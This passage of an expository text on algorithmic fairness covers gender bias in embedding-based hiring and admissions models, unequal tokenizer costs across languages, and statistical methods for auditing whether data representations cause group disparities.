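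Results for embeddings do not necessarily apply to chatbots that assess the same résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen generative models accepted male and female candidates. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points.

### An artificial bias in university admissions

Embeddings can also help a model reproduce bias in past decisions when an organisation trains it on those decisions, which ranking by similarity doesn't require. Isley, Gaebler and Goel measured this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 admissions round.

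Each application included a résumé, transcripts, short essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and added a bias of known size. If $Y$ is an applicant's original score, the biased score is

$$Y' = \begin{cases} Y + Z & \text{for men} \\ Y - Z & \text{for women,} \end{cases}$$

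where $Z$ is a random number with an average of $b$ and a standard deviation of 1. They varied $b$ from 0 to 2.5. At $b = 2.5$, the average man gains 2.5 points and the average woman loses 2.5.

They then converted the documents into embeddings with a widely used OpenAI model, keeping 250 numbers for each of the four kinds of document. They trained a regression model to predict the biased scores without including gender as a feature.

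To measure the model's bias, Isley and colleagues created a male and a female version of every application. Social scientists have long used this method to study employers, by sending out applications that are identical except for the name. A language model changed the pronouns, titles, family terms such as "daughter", and gendered jobs and organisations such as sororities. It also replaced the applicant's name with that of a past applicant of the appropriate gender from the same country. The bias of a model $h$ is the average difference between its scores for the two versions:

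$$\mathrm{bias}(h) = E[h(X_m) - h(X_f)].$$

We can calculate what this bias should be. Let $\mu(x)$ be the best prediction of the original score from an application's embedding, and $\pi(x)$ the probability, given the embedding, that the applicant is male. The artificial advantage depends only on gender, so the best prediction of the biased score is

$$\mu(x) + b\,\pi(x) - b\,(1 - \pi(x)) = \mu(x) - b + 2b\,\pi(x).$$

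Subtracting the prediction for the female version from that for the male version cancels the $-b$ and leaves

$$\mathrm{bias}(h) = \mathrm{bias}(\mu) + 2b\,E[\pi(X_m) - \pi(X_f)].$$

The first term is the baseline, the bias the model would have if it had learned from the original scores. The second is the artificial advantage multiplied by how far the changed cues shift the model's estimate of gender. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, the shift would be 0 and the second term would disappear. If the cues completely determined the estimate, the shift would be 1 and the model would reproduce the full $2b$ difference between men and women.

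In practice, the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. The May 2026 version of the paper gives a baseline of −0.67 and a shift of 0.912. At $b = 2.5$, the model's bias is therefore

$$-0.67 + 5 \times 0.912 = 3.89 \text{ points.}$$

The later version has slightly different estimates, −0.64 and 0.91, which give 3.91. So changing only the gender cues moved an application's score by more than half the distance between 10 and 17. The bias measured from the paired versions closely followed the formula.

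The researchers then admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As $b$ rose to 2.5, the share of women in the admitted class fell almost to zero. The class's average original score fell too, because the model was replacing stronger women with weaker men.

The size of the effect depends on the embedding model. When an openly available model was substituted and nothing else changed, the shift was only 0.67, which would reduce the second term at $b = 2.5$ from 4.56 points to 3.35.

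### Why the baseline favoured women

The negative baseline means that a model trained on the original scores would give female versions higher scores than male ones. Isley and colleagues found no clear sign that the admissions officers were biased against men, which could have explained this gap. Among applicants who were similar on the detailed admissions criteria, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

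A more likely explanation is that the embeddings miss something that matters for admission and is more common among women, perhaps public service. The model then rates any application that seems to come from a woman somewhat higher, much as employers who could not see criminal records may have guessed them from race. Missing information can therefore bias a model even when its labels are unbiased. Isley and colleagues suggest this as another possible explanation for the bias in Amazon's hiring tool.

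### Removing gender cues from the text

The simplest remedy is redaction, which removes names and replaces "he" and "she" with "they" before the model creates the embeddings. Redaction guarantees that the model shows no bias in the paired test, because it makes the male and female versions of the text identical.

A model can pass the paired test and still use gender. After redaction, a model could still predict applicants' gender with an AUC of 81.2%. Suppose the average probability it assigns to an applicant being male is 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. At $b = 2.5$, the formula for the biased prediction then gives men an extra 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points on average. The paired test would miss this advantage because it changes only the cues that redaction has already removed.

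The remaining clues may include word choice. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, cite research finding that women's résumés were more likely to contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's were more likely to contain "repaired" and "competed". They argue that removing every clue is infeasible and may be inadvisable, since some are inseparable from relevant achievements. For example, an applicant who captained a women's chess team would lose evidence of leadership if the software deleted the whole line.

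Redaction can still help a great deal. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 artificial résumés with biographies. They trained scoring models on scores deliberately biased by gender, then used separate, unbiased scores to identify the 100 best candidates in the test data. The table shows the range across the nine models.

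| Measure | Original biographies | Redacted biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Gender guessed correctly | 97% to 99.5% | 74.5% to 80% |
| Share of the best men who reached the model's top 100 | 90% to 98% | 78% to 86% |
| Share of the best women who reached the model's top 100 | 35% to 47% | 61% to 71% |

With the original biographies, women took only 19 to 25 of the top 100 places, although about half of the best candidates were women. Redaction brought the split between men and women to between 60–40 and 52–48. It also made the gap between how many of the best men and how many of the best women the models found much smaller, but did not close it. Real résumés are messier than these artificial ones and probably contain a wider range of clues to gender.

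### Averaging the male and female versions

Another remedy keeps the full text but scores both versions of each application and averages the results:

$$h_{\text{avg}}(x) = w\,h(x_m) + (1 - w)\,h(x_f),$$

where the developer chooses the weight $w$ between 0 and 1. This model also passes the paired test automatically, since the male and female versions of an application have the same average.

Averaging can remove useful information along with the bias. When $b = 0$, the model scored female versions about 0.67 points higher than male versions, probably compensating for something the embeddings had missed. Averaging with equal weights lowers each woman's score by about a third of a point and raises each man's by the same amount. If the original difference reflected real strengths, averaging penalises women unjustifiably. Isley and colleagues found that averaging produced a class with substantially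 fewer women and much weaker academic preparation than their own method did.

### Scoring applications on 396 criteria

Their method, rubric embeddings, represents each application by its scores on relevant criteria, rather than trying to remove unwanted information from an existing representation. The researchers worked with admissions officers to draw up 396 criteria, and language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored each application on them. Of these, 335 concern transcripts, such as grades in particular subjects, and 39 concern letters of recommendation, such as how strongly the writer endorses the applicant. Another 14 assess the essays and 8 summarise work experience. The prediction model receives these scores and some structured information, such as test results, but no demographic details.

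| Representation | AUC for guessing gender | Bias in the paired test at $b = 2.5$ | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 99.6% | 3.89 points | Reproduce most of the artificial advantage |
| Redacted embeddings | 81.2% | 0 by design | Remaining clues still reveal gender |
| Average of male and female versions | Not applicable | 0 by design | Also removes the baseline difference |
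| Rubric embeddings | 61.7% | Close to 0 | Depend on good criteria and fair weights |

At every level of bias, the rubric model admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest average original score. It kept its share of women because the criteria contained little information about gender. The model could hardly distinguish men from women, so the points added for men and subtracted for women acted mostly like random noise. If the average estimated probability that an applicant was male differed by only 0.05 between men and women, adding $b = 2.5$ points for men and subtracting the same for women would raise men's predicted scores relative to women's by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 points.

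The quality of the class held up because the criteria covered most of what the officers considered, so the model could predict the original scores well without the full text. Beyond the criteria, the ordinary embeddings add little information about an applicant's merit but a lot about gender, which helps predict only the biased part of the score. When the researchers gave a model both representations, it predicted the biased scores better and the original scores worse, as the feature-exclusion theorem allows.

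Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained models on random subsets of the rubric model's features, starting with a tenth of them. Bias in the paired test stayed near zero however few features they used, but the quality of the admitted class rose as they added more. A model that uses only a few gender-neutral criteria can therefore pass the test and still overlook strong applicants.

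The results were similar with two other learning methods and with an artificial advantage for White applicants, although the researchers did not create paired versions for race. Ordinary embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%.

### How far the admissions results extend

All this evidence comes from one master's programme, and the bias was artificial. It depended only on gender, whereas a real evaluator might penalise women more in some subjects than others, or only when they mention children. The formula covers only bias that, among applicants of the same gender, is unrelated to the rest of the application. More complicated real-world bias could be harder to keep out.

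Treating the officers' scores as the truth also favours the rubric. Its criteria came from the officers' scoring guide, and the researchers revised them when the model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgements, so it is unsurprising that the criteria predict those judgements well. If the officers undervalued some kinds of experience, the rubric might do the same.

To address this, Isley and colleagues repeated the analysis with students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses, adding an artificial advantage to the men's grades. The rubric model again selected students with higher actual grades than the model using ordinary embeddings did, and the share of women it selected changed much less as the advantage grew. Grades are more objective than admissions scores, but this test covered only admitted students who had enrolled. Measured by earlier grades and standardised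 test scores, the classes the rubric model selected were competitive but not always the best.

The language model that scores the criteria could be biased too. When the researchers used it to score the male and female versions separately, the scores for most criteria hardly changed, but a few differed detectably. They did not repeat the scoring with a different language model. Drawing up the criteria also took considerable time and expert help, which a small employer may not have.

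A model can also be biased in how it weights legitimate criteria. In a final experiment, the researchers gave an artificial advantage to applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. Major was one of the criteria, so the rubric model could learn to reward those majors directly. The model still showed almost no bias in the paired test and admitted more women than the model using ordinary embeddings. But as the advantage grew, the quality of the class it admitted declined and eventually fell below that of the other model's class. The paired test did not detect the problem because changing an applicant's name and pronouns does not change their major.

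## Splitting text into tokens

Before a language model can produce an embedding or an answer, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Joining the tokens restores the text, so tokenization changes only its form. But the same sentence can need many more tokens in one language than in another. People who write in the language that needs more tokens then pay more, wait longer for replies and can fit less text into a request.

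### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. Suppose the training text consists of "rent" eight times, "sent" four times, and "kodi", Swahili for rent, twice. The developer allows four merges, and ties go to the pair nearer the start of the word.

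| Merge | Times the pair occurs | "rent" | "sent" | "kodi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | r, e, n, t | s, e, n, t | k, o, d, i |
| e + n | 12 | r, en, t | s, en, t | k, o, d, i |
| en + t | 12 | r, ent | s, ent | k, o, d, i |
| r + ent | 8 | rent | s, ent | k, o, d, i |
| s + ent | 4 | rent | sent | k, o, d, i |

Most of the text is in English, so every merge goes to English words. "Kodi" has four letters, like "rent", but remains split into four tokens. Three more merges would make it a single token, but the tokenizer has reached its merge limit.

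Real vocabularies have roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens, and languages compete for them in the same way. Most tokenizers also start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Arabic letter two, and a Chinese or Burmese character three, so forming a single character in some scripts takes more than one merge.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer used nine tokens for a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, and one for the English word. GPT-2's vocabulary had a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", a scrap of web-page text, but its tokenizer split the Arabic for "why" into letters.

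### A sentence of 10 tokens and a sentence of 40

Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens in one language and its translation takes 40 in another. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical model that costs \$2 per million tokens, writes 50 tokens a second, and has a context window (the most text it can handle at once) of 128,000 tokens.

| | 10 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price of processing a million such sentences | \$20 | \$80 |
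| Time to write a reply of five such sentences | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Sentences that fit in the context window | 12,800 | 3,200 |
| Sentences in a billion tokens of training text | 100 million | 25 million |

Chat software often re-sends the whole conversation at every turn. After ten turns of one sentence each, it has sent 55 sentences, or 550 tokens in the first language and 2,200 in the second. The ratio is still four, but the difference has grown from 30 tokens to 1,650.

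Price tiers can also raise the cost ratio between languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, simulated an assistant on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs twice as much per input token once a request passes 200,000 tokens. French needed 1.41 times as many tokens as English, so it reached the higher price at turn 29, while English reached it at turn 41. In between, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as an English one.

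Extra tokens can also reduce accuracy. They leave less room in a request for worked examples or documents, and if a developer fixes the amount of training data in tokens, the model trains on less text in the affected language. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) reports that, other things being equal, models give a string lower probability when the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. This could make models less likely to produce text in the affected languages.

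### The first measurements

Two teams measured these differences in 2023 using FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences that professionals translated into some 200 languages. Translations keep the content the same, so a difference in length comes from the language and the tokenizer. The token premium of language $L$ is

$$P_L = \frac{\text{tokens for the sentences in } L}{\text{tokens for the same sentences in English}}.$$

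Petrov and colleagues found the highest premiums for Shan, which needed 15 times as many tokens as English on the tokenizer for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and nearly 19 times as many on GPT-2's. Even Portuguese, which had the lowest premium after English on GPT-4's tokenizer, needed about 50% more tokens than English. Processing time differed less than token counts did. RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but doesn't write it, took almost twice as long to process Shan as English.

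Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, compared the price and performance of language models in 22 languages. Some languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as English. Summarising news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic as in English. For most articles in those two languages, the 4,096-token window had no room for even one worked example, although such examples improved results in most languages where they fit. Costs also tended to be higher for languages whose main country ranked lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

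### How far the gaps have closed

OpenAI roughly doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary, to 200,000 tokens, with GPT-4o. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared the old and new tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian language and script. It also tested DeepSeek's tokenizer and one from Sarvam, a company that builds models for Indian languages. The table shows token premiums over English.

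| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 1.82 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

Most of the gap has closed for Hindi and Tamil on OpenAI's tokenizer, but Santali is slightly worse off than before. Sarvam's results show that a high premium isn't inevitable for Santali or its script.

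With the old tokenizer, the same words in Indian languages took between a quarter and about half as many tokens in Latin letters as in the languages' own scripts. The new tokenizer uses about the same number of tokens for both in most of these languages.

Serval found a similar pattern across a wider set of 124 translations, with a median premium between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The premium for Khmer ranged from 2.43 on Google's Gemma 3 to 14.32 on Mistral's Tekken. These ratios compare languages within one tokenizer, so they can't show which supplier is cheapest. Claude's generation-5 tokenizer had a moderate premium for French, 1.45, but used 84,000 tokens for an English text that the others encoded in 52,000 to 54,000.

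*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports tokens per word for African languages, so its ratios can be compared between tokenizers but not with the ratios above. Amharic took 7.36 tokens per word on GPT-5 and 2.47 on Gemma 4. Text in N'Ko, a West African script, took almost 9 on both, while Bambara in Latin letters took only 1.98 on GPT-5.

Switching to another model can save more money than improving the tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 chats. With GPT-4o, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. With Sarvam's larger model, it would cost about 5,000 rupees in Odia. They did not compare the quality of the answers.

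### Larger and rebalanced vocabularies

A larger vocabulary leaves room for more languages, but each token needs its own embedding. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers, 100,000 extra tokens add about 410 million numbers to the model. This matters more for small models than for large ones.

A developer can instead give some of the dominant language's tokens to other languages. Petrov and colleagues calculated that English text would need only 10% more tokens if English had a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, because the last tokens added stand for rare words. In an experiment by Serval, raising the French share of a tokenizer's training text from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it from 25% to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%.

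Training a tokenizer on equal amounts of text in each language doesn't guarantee equal token counts, however. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on the same content in each language and still found gaps between scripts. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that some languages needed more tokens than others for the same content, even when each tokenizer served a single language and had comparable training.

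A finished model is also hard to fix because its embeddings correspond to the old tokens, so a new tokenizer requires retraining at least the embeddings. A supplier could keep the tokenizer and change only what it charges, but the delay and the smaller effective context window would remain.

### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how BPE chooses its merges. Before each merge, their method finds the language with the worst compression on a set of translated sentences,

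$$\ell^{*} = \arg\min_{\ell} \frac{\text{number of sentences}}{\text{number of tokens in language } \ell},$$

and merges the most frequent pair in that language's text.

In the "rent" example, "rent" and "kodi" both start with four tokens. If English gets the first merge, "rent" drops to three tokens while "kodi" still has four, so the next merge goes to Swahili and makes "ko". After four merges, each word is two tokens: "r" and "ent", "kod" and "i". The whole training text takes 28 tokens, compared with 20 under ordinary BPE.

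With a realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 30 languages, average compression hardly changed, while inequality in token counts fell from 0.064 to 0.007, measured by a Gini coefficient where zero means perfect equality. The researchers also trained models with three billion parameters using a hybrid method that made half of its merges the ordinary way. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary BPE in 14 languages and lower in six, though most differences were within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that parity is harmless, because many scores were close to guessing. In Bengali, for example, the model with ordinary BPE scored 24.95%, where guessing would score 25%.

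### Models that read bytes

A model can treat every byte as a token instead of using a learned vocabulary. It can then process any script, and no language is disadvantaged by getting fewer merges. But languages still differ in how many characters they need and how many bytes each character takes. Petrov and colleagues found that Shan needed 3.94 times as many bytes as English, and Cantonese 0.87 times as many.

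The ratio of Shan to English sequence length falls from 15 with tokens to 3.94 with bytes, mostly because the English sequences get longer. An English token averages about five characters on Llama 3.2, according to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026). At that rate, an English sentence of 10 tokens becomes about 50 bytes. Its Shan translation goes from 150 tokens to about 200 bytes, so the model has longer sequences to process in both languages. Newer designs group bytes into larger units to shorten the sequences, but Foroutan and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether these designs treat languages equally.

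### Tokenization or scarce training text?

Languages with high premiums usually also have little training text, so comparing accuracy across languages cannot show how much each lowers accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in 16 African languages. The number of tokens per word explained up to 52% of the variation in accuracy in some cases and little in others, but scarce training text could produce the same correlation.

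Better evidence comes from changing the tokenizer while keeping the training text the same. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) did this with an earlier generation of models and concluded that a tokenizer made for one language mattered as much as the amount of text. The more recent *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* gave Spanish models a Spanish tokenizer. On one benchmark, they then scored only 1.1 points below the English model. On ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions, the gap narrowed only from 14.3 points to 11.8, so the tokenizer accounted for about a sixth of it.

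Altıntaş and Raffel (2026), in *MoTo*, built a small tokenizer for each of 21 languages and merged their vocabularies. Models with one billion parameters did better in 18 of the languages with this method than with Llama 3's tokenizer, and English performance held up. However, the models trained on a fixed number of tokens, so a tokenizer that encodes text in fewer tokens also lets them train on more text. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the additional text. The method also requires identifying the language of the text, which is awkward when people mix languages.

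In the largest experiment, reported in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and measured how well each predicted text in 31 languages. In the main comparison, where only the tokenizer varied, the language of the text explained 99.4% of the variation in scores, leaving at most 0.6% for the tokenizer. The scores are averages per byte, so they differ between languages partly because scripts use different numbers of bytes per character. The 99.4% therefore doesn't show that scarce text causes nearly all of the gap.

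Within each language, the choice of tokenizer measurably affected results, and it tended to matter most where training text was scarcest. Extending the tokenizer's training text from six languages to all 31 improved predictions in 30 of them, with no measurable harm to English. But giving the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text to the languages with the least model-training text backfired. Predictions worsened most in Tamil, which received the largest share. The damage was about half as large when no document was repeated in the model's training.

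Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text to learn embeddings for the extra tokens. In the "rent" example, a single token for "kodi" would occur only twice, so a model would have little from which to learn its meaning. In a larger Swahili text, a shorter piece such as "ko" would also appear in other words, so the model would see it more often than the whole word. If they are right, a fairer vocabulary improves accuracy only when there is enough text to learn the new tokens. It lowers prices and shortens delays even without that text, because both depend directly on the token count.

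The evidence suggests that tokenization causes part of the accuracy gap, but for most languages with a reasonable tokenizer, scarce text is probably the larger cause. There is less evidence about the worst-served languages, such as Santali and Shan. The two languages with the least training text in Meister and colleagues' experiment were Bengali and Tamil, which are much better represented online.

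## Testing whether a representation causes a disparity

Many of the studies described so far changed one part of a record, retrained the model and measured how much the gap between groups changed. An organisation can run the same experiment on its own system before deploying it. The main difficulties are that chance alone can change the gap, and that an audit can compare groups only if people's membership in them has been recorded.

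### The basic experiment

The tester changes one choice about the representation and keeps everything else the same. A program uses a number called the random seed to split the data into training and test sets, and often to set the model's starting weights, so two models that differ only in their seeds can have different gaps between groups. The tester should train both versions of the model with the same seed, so that they share a split, and then repeat the comparison with other seeds.

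Suppose a lender wants to know whether replacing exact incomes with four ranges widens its equal opportunity gap. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Seed | Four ranges | Exact income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 12.0 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

If the lender had trained each version once, it might have compared the ranges under seed 2 (9 points) with exact income under seed 4 (12 points) and concluded that the ranges were fairer. In every matched pair, however, the disparity was larger with the ranges. The average difference is 3.6 points (standard error 0.4, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 4.7). If the lender treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the interval would widen to between −1.2 and 8.4, and it couldn't tell whether the ranges had any effect.

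This interval covers only the randomness in splitting the data and training the model. All five seeds reuse the same applicants, and next year's applicants may differ. To estimate how much the gap depends on which applicants were sampled, auditors usually resample the people in the test set many times (a bootstrap) and measure how the gap varies. A bootstrap on a single trained model misses the variation between seeds, which can be larger. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports such a case in a speech recognition model trained with six seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread in results across seeds was 2.7 times wider than the bootstrap interval from one run. The researchers also varied how strongly the model compressed its audio representation. In 23 of 30 comparisons, changing the seed moved the fairness measure more than changing the compression did.

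Group averages can also hide changes in individual decisions. Two models may each approve 60% of both groups and still disagree about which people to approve. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes earlier research showing that a model can look fair by the usual measures even when many of its individual decisions are arbitrary. It therefore helps to measure how many people receive a different decision, as well as how much the gap between groups changes.

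### Removing one step at a time

Real systems prepare data in several steps, such as filling in missing values, encoding categories and selecting features. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, tested 69 such steps in 37 publicly available programs that used five datasets. To test a step, they removed it, retrained the model and compared its decisions with the original model's for the same people in the test data. They repeated this ten times. A model can't run without an encoding, so they replaced encoders with one-hot columns rather than removing them.

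For each group, let $g$ be the number of people the step moves from refusal to approval, $l$ the number it moves the other way, and $n$ the size of the group. The effect of the step is

$$\frac{g_B - l_B}{n_B} - \frac{g_A - l_A}{n_A}.$$

Since $g - l$ is the number of extra approvals a group gets because of the step, this equals the change in the difference between the groups' approval rates. In one program that used the German credit data, a step that kept only the most predictive features turned good ratings into bad ones for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men, which shifted the difference by 2.5 percentage points in women's favour.

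That program had a second step, which compressed the features into two numbers. Women received good ratings 11.7 points less often than men without either step, and 0.5 points more often with both. The selection step's 2.5 points are a small part of this change, and the compression step alone did not produce the change either. Testing steps one at a time can therefore miss an effect that depends on two of them, although some of the discrepancy may be noise in a dataset of 1,000 people.

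Methods that rebalance the training data by adding or deleting records changed the gap most. Rescaling numerical features usually did little, though it moved the German credit gap in opposite directions depending on the learning method. Numbering the categories also changed the gap in some programs. One program for predicting who survived the Titanic turned passengers' surnames into a feature with 667 categories for 891 people, and the arbitrary order of the category numbers affected its predictions.

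Deleting records with missing values introduced bias in two of the Titanic programs, while filling in the values did less harm in two others. Bhatti and colleagues found the reverse on average. Their evidence is stronger because the Titanic programs also differed in other ways, but the disagreement is another reason to test each system separately.

A newer method tests whether it is safe to mix encodings. Kopp and colleagues use a shuffling test to measure how much a model relies on each feature, then repeat it after switching some features to another encoding. They average the changes in reliance for each encoding and take the standard deviation of these averages across encodings. If the result is near zero, mixing encodings should not favour some features over others. The calculation doesn't need the true outcomes, so a tester can run it on combinations of characteristics that are rare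 in the data.

### Trying every combination

Because steps interact, a tester may want to try them in every combination. Psychologists developed this approach, called multiverse analysis, after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers could often analyse the same data in several defensible ways and report only one. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied the method to models that use American census data to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance.

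| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither as features | 4 |
| Leave certain racial groups out of the training data | 5 |
| Rescale numerical features | 2 |
| Use exact ages or one of three binnings | 4 |
| Use exact incomes or one of three binnings | 4 |
| Number ordered categories or use one-hot columns | 2 |
| Learning method | 4 |
| What to balance between the training and test sets | 4 |
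| Cutoff for a positive decision | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 pipelines. Each treatment of income appears in 15,360 of them, and each of those has a counterpart that differs only in how it treats income. The analysis therefore repeats the basic experiment thousands of times under different conditions.

Simson and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. The results ranged from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference). Unfairness was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so a developer could often have found a fairer model that was about as accurate.

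The choice of what to balance between the training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation in unfairness. Its interaction with the cutoff explained another 31.3%, and the cutoff alone 8.1%. No single effect involving binning, encoding or the removal of race and sex explained more than 0.8%. Taken at face value, this suggests that representation matters much less than the split and the cutoff.

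A likely reason is that some groups are tiny. The smallest makes up 0.01% of the data, so one extra correct prediction can greatly change its true positive rate. Pipelines with the same balancing rule probably also shared the same split, so part of the rule's apparent importance may come from which few members of small groups landed in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five seeds and got similar results, but each seed would have produced new splits with the same problem. Binning and encoding could still matter for the larger groups, because a measure that compares only the two most different groups can hide such effects.

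The second part of the study kept each model and its predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. An evaluator could compare all racial groups separately or combine every minority into one group, include or exclude certain groups, and use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. These choices give 28 evaluations per model. On an unfairness scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models. Simson and colleagues closely examined two models that had scored 0.638 and 1, and found that both scored 0 under another evaluation.

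Combining groups can easily hide a disparity. Suppose a model identifies 80% of eligible people in the majority, 81% of 900 eligible people in group B and 40% of 100 in group C. Its rate for B and C combined is 76.9%, only 3.1 points below the majority's, even though the rates for B and C differ by 41 points.

Simson and colleagues call choosing the most flattering evaluation "fairness hacking". Publishing all 28 results makes this much harder, because readers can see whether the headline figure is typical. The evaluations also take little compute, as they require no retraining. But the size of the spread depends on which options the analyst includes, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage some of these, such as excluding small groups from the test. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) similarly found that conclusions about the same model changed with the fairness measure, the cutoff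 and the definition of the groups.

An organisation can find the decisions that matter without training every pipeline. A random 1% of the pipelines, about 600, gave almost the same estimates of each decision's importance as the full set. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a collection of datasets for fairness research, cites Multiversum, a Python package that helps run these analyses.

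### Predicting the protected attribute

Several of the studies above trained a separate model to guess a protected attribute from the record, and scored the guesses with AUC. An auditor can run this test before anyone trains the model that will make decisions. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups:

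$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{\Pr(\text{guess B} \mid A) + \Pr(\text{guess A} \mid B)}{2}.$$

If 90% of applicants belong to group A, guessing "A" every time is 90% accurate but has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Feldman and colleagues linked this rate to the 80% rule, a guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The rule treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the groups' approval rates, and use the lender's decisions as guesses about group membership, with "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused. The guess is wrong for the members of A who were refused and the members of B who were approved, so

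$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{(1 - \pi_A) + \pi_B}{2}.$$

If the lender breaks the 80% rule, $\pi_A$ is at least $1.25\,\pi_B$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{BER} \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\pi_B}{8}.$$

With approval rates of 60% and 40%, for example, the balanced error rate is 40%, below the threshold of 45%. If no method can guess the group from the features with a balanced error rate of 45% or less, then no decision rule that uses those features and approves 40% of group B can break the 80% rule. An auditor could therefore clear a dataset without seeing the lender's model.

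That guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. Nobody can try every possible method of guessing, so a failed attempt may only mean that the auditor's model was too weak. The threshold also moves closer to 50% as approvals become rarer. If an employer hires 8% of group B, the auditor has to tell a balanced error rate of 49% from one of 50%. The auditor can't do this with 1,000 test people from each group, because the standard error is about 1.1 points. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) makes the general point that a decision rule can have a severe disparate impact while its balanced error rate stays close to 50%. For example, an employer that hires 2% of group A and 1% of group B breaks the 80% rule badly, but its decisions have a balanced error rate of 49.5%.

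As Tschantz pointed out, though, a model may not use the group membership that its features reveal.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, studied this problem in neural networks that detect disease from chest X-rays. Such a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer combines those numbers into a diagnosis. A common test keeps the first part of the network and trains a new final layer to predict race. The researchers applied this test to two networks trained to detect disease and two that had never been trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUC for identifying patients of each race.

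| Source of the numbers | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday images | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

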